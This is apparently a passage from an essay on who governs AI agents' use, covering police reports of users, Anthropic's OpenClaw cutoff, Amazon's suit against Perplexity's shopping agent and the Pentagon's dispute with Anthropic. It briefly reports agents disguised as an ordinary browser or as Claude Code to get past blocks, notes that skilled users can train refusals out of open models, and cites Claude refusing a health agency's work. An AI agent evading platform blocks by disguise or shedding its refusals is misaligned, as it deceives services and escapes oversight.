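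Tom's Hardware describes a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI after he talked to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and got eight years' probation. In August, Anthropic told the San Francisco police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he had bought an AR-15 rifle. The police didn't arrest him. A company isn't a neutral judge of a threat against its own chief executive, though anyone may report a threat against themselves.

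Companies now have more reason to report users to the police. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over its failure to report, and Florida's attorney general sued the company in June over a shooting at Florida State University. A user whom a company reports needlessly has weaker grounds to sue, because the privacy policy usually reserves the right to disclose user information.

### The therapist's duty in Tarasoff

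American courts dealt with a similar conflict in the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

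Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's supreme court ruled that therapists can owe a duty to someone who isn't their patient. If a therapist concludes, or should have concluded by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious threat to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

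The law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from one another. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It found no such relationship between the campus police and either Poddar or Tarasoff, so the police had no duty to warn her.

A therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge danger, and can lose a licence for judging badly. A reviewer at an AI developer has only a few messages from a stranger who may be writing a thriller, which is a reason to expect less of the developer. But a therapist has to break a promise of confidentiality to warn anyone. A developer has made no such promise, so it has less reason to stay silent, and its users have less protection if it reports them too soon.

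Courts and legislatures have also told therapists roughly what the law expects. In 1985 California limited their liability to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Texas Supreme Court refused to impose the duty at all in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). Professional rules generally let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent a reasonably certain death. OpenAI's revised criteria can apply even when the user names no target, so the company may report people whom a Californian therapist would have no duty to report.

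One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* warned that more people would die because dangerous patients would stop confiding in therapists or never start treatment. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) provides some evidence for this. It compared American states over time and found about 5% more homicides where the law made warnings mandatory. That's a single study of a rare crime, and chatbots aren't therapists. Still, if people learn that a rant to a chatbot can lead to a police visit, some will stop typing and lose any calming effect the conversation might have had.

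The campus police in Berkeley detained Poddar and released him, so a report to the police doesn't always protect the victim. The duty the court imposed was to protect Tarasoff, and calling the authorities would only sometimes fulfill that duty. When a developer reports a threat against a landlord to the police, it should at least ask whether anyone will warn the landlord.

### What independent review would require

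Much of the work on closed accounts is administrative. The company would have to tell the user which rule they broke and how, and send the appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. That person would need access to the conversation, a deadline, and the power to restore the account. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for outside dispute settlement, but that probably wouldn't help the tenant, because Anthropic says only certain features of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

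The 11.4 million bans are too many for full hearings, and most probably don't deserve one. A company could reasonably give priority to long-standing or paying customers and to people whose agents were in the middle of something urgent.

Reports to the police need a different procedure, with review afterwards, because a threat to shoot people in the next hour can't wait for a committee. When California police obtain electronic records in an emergency, they normally have three court days to ask a court to approve it. A similar rule could require developers to send every voluntary report to an outside reviewer within a few days, and to tell the user once that was safe.

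The reviewer should also see a sample of cases in which staff considered calling the police and decided not to. Otherwise, people would examine these decisions only when a massacre followed. With these reviews, more strangers would read people's private messages, so the reviewers would also need strict duties of confidentiality.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a company to offer independent appeals. In January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension that May, but objected that Facebook's rules didn't provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook changed the suspension to two years. The board had made Facebook follow its own rules, and users of Claude and ChatGPT currently have no outside body that can do the same for them. But the board decides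 perhaps a few dozen cases a year, while Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months.

Abiri objects that the board doesn't address why the company should hold the power, and this would apply to any appeal body a developer set up. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that companies can adopt fair procedures, but this doesn't change the fact that the people they govern never consented to their authority. The objection is weaker when a developer closes an account, because it is refusing to supply its own product. A prompt, impartial appeal would give most banned users what they could reasonably ask for.

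Abiri's objection has more force against reports to the police, because the companies scan hundreds of millions of private conversations and apply a written threshold to them. The companies can answer that anybody may report a threat to the police without a mandate from voters, but what they do looks much more like policing than like a neighbour reporting an overheard threat. A legislature ought to decide when a developer must report a user, when it may, and when it must not.

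The courts could answer this question in British Columbia's lawsuit before any legislature does. The therapists' rule also came from a lawsuit over a killing, and the courts took seven years to establish it.

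## OpenClaw and Perplexity: when a rule protects a business

A developer that reports a threat to the police is at least trying to protect somebody else. Other company rules, such as OpenAI's ban on training rival models, mainly protect the company's income. Two disputes over such rules ran through 2026. Anthropic stopped people from running an outside agent on a flat-rate subscription, and Amazon tried to keep another company's shopping agent out of its store.

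### OpenClaw and the flat-rate subscription

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a side project. It gives the model tools and a lasting memory, and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. It works with several companies' models, but many people ran it on Claude through an ordinary subscription costing $20 to $200 a month.

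Flat rates work because people stop to rest, whereas an agent can run all night. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), one OpenClaw agent working for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at Anthropic's pay-as-you-go prices. Even the lower figure would equal five months of fees on the most expensive plan. Anthropic's actual losses were presumably smaller, since these figures reflect its prices rather than its costs.

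Anthropic had started to restrict this in January, when it began blocking outside tools that posed as Claude Code, its own programming agent. In February it stated in its documentation that subscriptions didn't cover use in other products. Many OpenClaw users carried on anyway. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on X that subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports. The change took effect the next day, whereas Anthropic had given five weeks' notice of its November usage policy.

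People could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but they had to pay for what they used, and some reported costs 10 to 50 times higher. Anthropic offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage. It also offered full refunds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

Cherny said that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand, that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that it wanted to give priority to customers of its own products. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. Claude Code did stay in the subscription, but Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, so he was now criticising a competitor. He also credited Cherny with reducing the impact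 by personally contributing improvements that made OpenClaw cheaper to run. Those contributions suggest that Cherny did not want to kill OpenClaw.

In May, Anthropic partly reversed the change. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that subscribers got a separate monthly credit to spend on outside tools such as OpenClaw. Many who replied to the announcement were angry, and some said they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

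### When one contract holds prices and safety rules

The April change governed pricing and access, not safety. An OpenClaw agent could still do everything it had done the week before, good or bad, if its owner paid the new prices. A company needs no public mandate to set its prices, just as the van's owner needs none to start charging by the mile.

But the same contract contains Anthropic's safety rules, and Anthropic can close an account for breaking either kind of rule. Suppose one user disguises OpenClaw as Claude Code to keep the flat rate, and another uses Claude to stalk a former partner. The first has cost Anthropic some money, and closing the account seems a heavy penalty when Anthropic could bill that user for the difference.

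Users also have different reasons to obey the two kinds of rule. Even someone who thinks Anthropic had no right to write the rule against stalking should obey it, because stalking harms the victim. The only reason to obey a pricing rule is that the user agreed to it. If a company describes both as "responsible use", users may start to suspect that its safety rules are about money too.

A pricing rule can even make safety rules less effective. Someone who stopped using Claude in April because of the cost was no longer bound by Anthropic's rules on harassment and tracking, which they may never have objected to. If their new model came with looser rules, the people their agent dealt with lost some protection because of a dispute over computing costs.

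### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Suppose the tenant, still without heating, asks it to buy an electric heater. The assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

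Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon also says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity restarted it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity replied that Amazon was really worried about advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it (The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

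The main claim rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The tenant had given Comet permission to use the account, but Amazon hadn't. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that Amazon would probably win on this point and temporarily barred Comet from customers' accounts, CyberScoop reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put her order on hold while it considered the case.

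Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity, including the ACLU in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined. On 4 August the court lifted the ban. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could criminalize ordinary people who use agents. They kept the ruling narrow and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

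Amazon has since relied more on those terms. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, and customers who tried to shop through Muse got a message that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge narrowed that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet decided the whole case.

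The August ruling protects Perplexity better than it protects the tenant. If the user is the one entering Amazon's site, they are also the one breaking its terms. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users. Amazon would probably rather not sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

### Another company's terms inside the agent

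Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to circumvent other platforms' terms. Suppose the tenant's agent runs on Claude, and Amazon blocks it halfway through buying the heater. If the tenant tells it to pose as an ordinary browser and try again, the agent should refuse. It's less clear whether the policy also forbids shopping openly on a site whose terms restrict agents, since breaking a term isn't quite the same as circumventing it.

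In Christina Lee's account, the shadow principal is the developer, but here a retailer also influences the agent through the developer. If Amazon tightened its terms, the tenant's agent would have to refuse more requests, even if neither Anthropic nor any legislature had considered the change. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. There's no sign that Anthropic wrote the rule for Amazon's benefit, but the tenant can't check whether it did.

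Anthropic has good reasons for some version of the rule. Many platforms' terms protect people, for example by banning fake reviews or stolen accounts. Developers also risk being sued. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a law firm's guide by Melcher, Culp and Harned, advises them to build agents that identify themselves and respect platforms' terms, partly because they could face claims for breach of contract, trespass or computer fraud.

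Still, the rule gives a ban on comparing prices the same weight as a ban on fake reviews. Anthropic could limit it to terms that protect people or security, and leave platforms to enforce their purely commercial terms. The agent would then have to tell the two apart, which could be difficult because companies tend to describe commercial terms as security measures.

### The case for agents that serve users

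In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expected fights like Amazon's. They distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both. Large online platforms are go-betweens that take a cut and decide what the two sides can do. A platform's own agent would know its user as well as a close friend does, and could use that knowledge to steer them towards whatever earned the platform the most.

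Kapoor and colleagues expect most early agents to be like this, because the big platforms already have the users, data and money. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which act only for the user and run on the user's own computer or an encrypted private cloud. Governments would support these with public computing power, open models and technical standards, and would stop platforms from blocking them. They consider it too fragile to build advocates on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company can change its strategy. OpenClaw's users got one day's notice when this happened to them.

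*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues that people should have a legal right to use any tool they like to reach their data and the systems they depend on. Boulos works for Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right. He, Kolt and Lazar also co-wrote *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), which proposes three principles for agents' access to the web.

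Under the principle of delegation, people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. The agent needs no right of its own, because it exercises the user's right. Pattison and colleagues answer the objection that Amazon can forbid customers to share an account with a friend. They argue that the friend gets something without having to pay for it, while an AI agent gains nothing and would never have been a customer.

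That's true of the software but less obviously true of Perplexity. Comet's screenshots go to the company's servers, and it could learn a good deal from them about what people buy. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent collecting training data for its developer would exceed what the user had delegated, but somebody would have to find out that it was happening.

The second principle is that platforms and agents should both be transparent. Platforms should say which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the person they act for. Where people can browse anonymously, an agent should only have to show that someone has authorised it. If Amazon is right that Comet posed as Chrome and that Muse doesn't identify itself, both agents violate this principle.

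The third, proportional restriction, lets a platform limit agents only in response to concrete risks. The limit must serve its aim, no milder measure would be enough, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits. Acceptable aims include managing server load, preventing fraud and protecting third parties' privacy. Locking in customers or keeping out competitors is not an acceptable aim. Protecting advertising revenue probably isn't either, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

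### What the platforms say

Amazon's objections to Muse concern both its customers' security and its own business. It says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, which would be a serious security problem. Meta says Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. Amazon also complains that agents skip the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Customers may get worse recommendations as a result, but if they don't mind, the skipping mainly hurts Amazon.

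Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which are supposed to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair if the agent is a business coming between a shop and its customers, but weaker if the agent is more like the customer's own browser. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning supports the second view, at least for the hacking law.

The load that agents put on platforms is also a real problem. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can create 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. But most AI traffic comes from companies gathering training data. By one estimate, based on sites that use the security company Cloudflare, these companies produced 32 times as much traffic as users' agents at one point in 2025. The three principles wouldn't protect those companies. A platform could limit how fast a user's agent makes requests,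 or charge a fee, before banning it.

The platforms have a point about fraud, because an agent with the right password looks just like a thief with a stolen one. Having agents identify themselves would help honest agents more than it would stop thieves, who can lie. Some sites may also need to keep agents out to remain usable. In March 2026, a Claude-based agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, and the site banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept that ban because a few hundred such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check the pages.

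Platforms can also reply that the servers are theirs. US antitrust law mostly supports them, since companies have had no general duty to help their rivals since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Pattison and colleagues don't dispute this, but they want legislatures to change the law. They add that the law has long accepted ad blockers and screen readers for blind people, although these also change how people experience a website.

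Anthropic's April rule does fairly well on proportionality, if we treat Anthropic as a platform too. Server load is an acceptable reason, and charging by use is milder than a ban. The rule's weak point is that it treats Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, differently. If heavy use was the problem, Anthropic could have charged for heavy use by any tool. Cherny's improvements to OpenClaw suggest that the outside tool did waste some computing power, but also that Anthropic could have tried fixing the waste first.

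### What leaving costs the user

As Stocker and Lehr warned, an agent's memory of its user can make it hard to leave, and Kapoor and colleagues expect it to lock people in more tightly than any website does. OpenClaw avoids part of this problem by storing its memory in files on the user's computer, so the user can change the model and keep the agent.

But the new model may do the job less well. According to The Decoder, Claude probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic because it was the strongest model on the market that spring. OpenAI still supported OpenClaw, but it's unclear how long any company can offer flat rates to users whose agents run around the clock. The rivals' terms may differ only while one needs customers more than the other.

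Leaving helps even less against Amazon, because its rule covers outside agents in general. The tenant can buy a heater from another shop, but changing agents won't help them buy it from Amazon. Boulos argues that blocking agents has become an industry-wide practice, so moving to another platform doesn't restore the user's freedom either.

Open-weight models free users more completely from a company's control. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. Some OpenClaw users looked into this after the April change. Once someone has the model at home, no company can raise its price, close their account or pass their conversations to the police. The only remaining contract is the licence that came with the download, and there are no company-run filters. The model still has the refusals it learned in training, but a skilled user can remove them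 with further training.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that open models aren't fully independent. A platform company's licence may forbid agents that take revenue from its platform, Chinese models have to follow Chinese government rules, and the strongest models need expensive computers. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones. Even so, a developer that knows its customers could leave has a reason to treat them better, including those who never leave.

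### Leaving the landlord's protection behind

Exit lets a tenant escape a good privacy rule as easily as a bad pricing rule. With an open model, the tenant could have the file on the landlord's family within days. The landlord never chose a developer, so the landlord can't respond by choosing a stricter one.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that user-controlled agents may embolden malicious people, but still call them a Pareto improvement on platform agents if suitable safeguards are in place. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it's hard to see how the landlord's family would be no worse off. Their main safeguard is a system of credentials that would trace an agent's actions to an accountable person or company. Other agents could refuse to deal with one that had no credentials. Credentials could protect the landlord when the tenant's agent writes to lenders,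 but they wouldn't stop the agent from compiling public records on a home computer.

So the ease of leaving is a good defence of a rule like Anthropic's April one, since users who take their agent elsewhere lose only some money and a weekend of their time. When a rule protects third parties, being able to leave easily shows only that the developer isn't trapping the user. It also means the rule mostly stops people who don't care enough to switch.

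The agent's refusal still has some value, because a tenant who is furious at midnight may give up and feel differently in the morning. Only a law could stop a tenant who is willing to spend the weekend installing another model.

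## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

A tenant who dislikes an AI developer's rules can switch to another developer, and so can the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help it switch. But in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two of its rules, and when the company refused, the government labelled it a risk to national security. The Pentagon is a military customer, so its case differs from the tenant's, but no other dispute has been so directly about who may limit what people do with an AI model.

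### Two limits and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special models called Claude Gov. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

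The Pentagon was also free of most of the enforcement that a tenant faces. Claude Gov's monitoring can't block a request, and Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it has delivered. The two limits were promises in a contract, though Anthropic could still use training to influence what the model would do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", which meant the developer could add no limits beyond the law. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

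Amodei said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". A government may lawfully collect many scattered records about its citizens, but before AI, it never had enough staff to read them all.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

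On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two separate statutes. The next morning his under secretary Emil Michael, who had just called Anthropic hostile in a memo, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

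### Two statutes, two rulings

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

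Lin didn't make the Pentagon buy anything. Both sides accepted that it could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

The other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which upheld it by two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. This statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The statute applies to what a supplier does to the product's function, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in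 AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

The majority worried that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The evidence for this was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, so the court relied on training and possible updates. The court also cited refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. In the incident Lin describes, a public health agency ran into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude.

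Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it. Otherwise a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's example is a software company that the government could now call a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. If the definition covers nearly every supplier, it does little to pick out the dangerous ones, though Katsas is right that "any person" is broader than "an adversary".

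The two courts can both be right about the statutes, which are worded differently. Their findings on the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and noted that officials had kept dealing with the company during its years of campaigning for AI safety. Lin found that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

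This is partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon's desire for reliable software could explain why it stopped using Claude, but not why a company that makes army boots shouldn't use Claude for its accounts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably succeed because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its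 own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's injunction also stands, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in her case as of 12 October.

### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether developers may rightfully set usage rules. Lin ruled that the government can't punish a company for arguing in public, and that an open contract term isn't sabotage. Katsas ruled that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier whose limits it finds dangerous.

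Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks of military AI. But the ruling only allows the Pentagon to refuse Claude with the limits; it doesn't oblige Anthropic to sell Claude without them. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge had to decide whether the government could force the company to do so.

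The rulings have even less bearing on civilians. Michael said on a podcast in March that Boeing could "have at it" if it wanted to build commercial jets with Claude (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*). He objected only to Boeing using Claude for fighter jets, because he didn't trust a model shaped by Anthropic's policy preferences to help design weapons.

### Refusing to take part

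People may generally refuse to help with something they think is wrong, even if it's legal and the person asking has a right to do it. In a state with the death penalty, a doctor can decline to give the injection, because the state's authority to carry out the execution doesn't oblige that particular doctor to help. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about complicity with the phrase "in good conscience." A group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing and told the court that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

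The argument is easier to defend because it requires only that Anthropic have authority over its own conduct, as the van's owner does, and not over the military. Even some of the Pentagon's supporters accept that much. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier of something critical keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work.

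That complaint would be fair if refusals came as a surprise. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to make that call. A company has good reason to refuse work on grounds of conscience before it signs a contract, but much less reason to reopen the terms during a raid. These two limits, however, had been in the Pentagon's usage policy from the beginning.

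Amodei's point about reliability doesn't depend on conscience, just as a company that prints a maximum load on its ladders isn't claiming moral authority over the people who climb them. Anthropic probably knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, although the Pentagon also tests each model before using it. A limit based on reliability should end when the model becomes reliable enough. The limit on surveillance depends much more on the company's values, since a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

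### Terms of service and the Constitution

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) makes a more careful version of this objection. Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both limits and calls the designation an abuse of power, but objects that a private company's board was deciding, on behalf of almost 350 million Americans, what their military may do. Nobody elected the board, and a new chief executive could quietly drop the limits. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and shareholders may not want to keep limits that cost the company money. Lazar's view that authority over a community must come from that community supports the same objection.

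But this is an argument for letting Congress decide, and it gives Hegseth limited support because the all-lawful-uses rule came from a memo by an appointed official. What the rule permits depends on what the law forbids, and in practice the government's own lawyers are the first to decide that. For secret programmes, they may be the only ones. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was going to intercept their messages.

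It's also doubtful that Anthropic decided what the military may do. If Claude had been the only capable model, refusing to supply it for some purpose would have come close to setting military policy. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and within hours of the deadline OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. So Anthropic mostly decided what it would sell. That weakens the charge that a company was governing the military, but also means the two limits may have protected very few people.

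### Whether private limits keep laws from being written

Gantt also claims that private limits weaken the pressure to legislate. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested and no committee would have held a hearing. Americans would have relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow those terms, but Anthropic couldn't monitor compliance inside classified systems and judges would hesitate to enforce the promise. By contrast, when a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s, the public reaction led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

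This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's limits were in force for about two years with little public attention, which fits the theory. Yet Gantt also complains that Congress failed to act on advertising cookies and infinite scrolling, where no company's restraint had reduced the pressure to legislate. The 1978 law came after agencies had spied on Americans for decades, which is a lot of harm to accept in order to get lawmakers' attention. Private rules also sometimes become public ones. State courts adopt the American Bar Association's drafts, and the EU's lawmakers listed usage restrictions among the safeguards against fake intimate images.

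Defenders of the limits reply that Congress is dysfunctional, so private limits are the only ones for now. Gantt answers that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than visibly having none. That seems too strong, because people are better off when the government doesn't watch them, even if the protection is fragile.

The defenders' argument has a different weakness. A legislature that hasn't banned something may have overlooked it, or may have chosen to leave it legal. A company that treated every such case as a gap in the law could keep adding bans indefinitely. Anthropic's surveillance argument is fairly good on this point, because Amodei named what had changed since lawmakers last considered the issue. A developer could do the same for its other stopgap rules and say what kind of law would lead it to withdraw them.

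### From the Pentagon to the tenant

The argument that elected officials should decide doesn't directly help the tenant, who has no electoral mandate. But a private person may do anything the law doesn't forbid, while a government needs legal authority for what it does to people. "All lawful uses" is therefore a more natural demand from a tenant than from an army, and the tenant can do far less damage with it. Yet accepting the demand would also let the tenant have the agent compile the file on the landlord's family, since that may be legal. The family have interests of their own, and most of their constitutional rights protect them only from the state.

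The complicity argument applies to some of the tenant's requests. If the agent compiled that file, Claude would be doing the harmful work itself, so Anthropic may refuse for much the same reason it refused mass surveillance. But OpenAI would not be complicit in any wrong if ChatGPT wrote the tenant one honest letter to a legislator about a housing bill. OpenAI may still prefer, for business reasons, to keep out of politics.

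The Pentagon could also bargain. It started with a looser policy, negotiated over draft clauses for months and met with the company's chief executive. A tenant gets only the standard terms, so a refusal that would be fair between two powerful organisations can be less fair to a tenant.

Gantt's worry about displaced laws may apply even more to personal agents. The Pentagon's dispute made headlines and led to two court rulings. When an agent refuses a tenant's request, almost nobody hears about it, and a landlord who never learns about the file has no reason to ask for a privacy law. If lawmakers hear from anyone, it will probably be users whose agents refused them.

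The claim that nothing else protects people is true of the landlord's family, at least for files built from public records. It isn't true of letters to legislators, or of tenants answering their own eviction lawsuits. The Constitution or the licensing laws already leave people free to do these things, so a developer that restricts either use is overriding a decision the law has made.

### When officials act without a statute

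Even if elected governments should set these limits, an official's order does not always carry the public's authority. No statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors. Other events in 2026 were less clear-cut.

In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice.

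Officials may have had good safety reasons, and unlike Anthropic's policy staff, they answer to an elected president. But Congress wrote the export laws to control what leaves the country, and it never voted to require a licence for releasing an AI model. A tenant whose agent ran on one of the withdrawn models lost the agent for 19 days during a dispute, and had little way to predict it.

According to Gantt, Anthropic responded that limits like these should be set under a statute, through an open and fair process based on technical evidence. Gantt takes this as a sign that the company itself sees the case for public law. The same reasoning might apply to Anthropic's decisions to ban users.

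In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Anyone can read OpenAI's policy and complain that the company has never defined "lobbying", but people outside the government can't criticize the testing rules in this way because they aren't allowed to see them.
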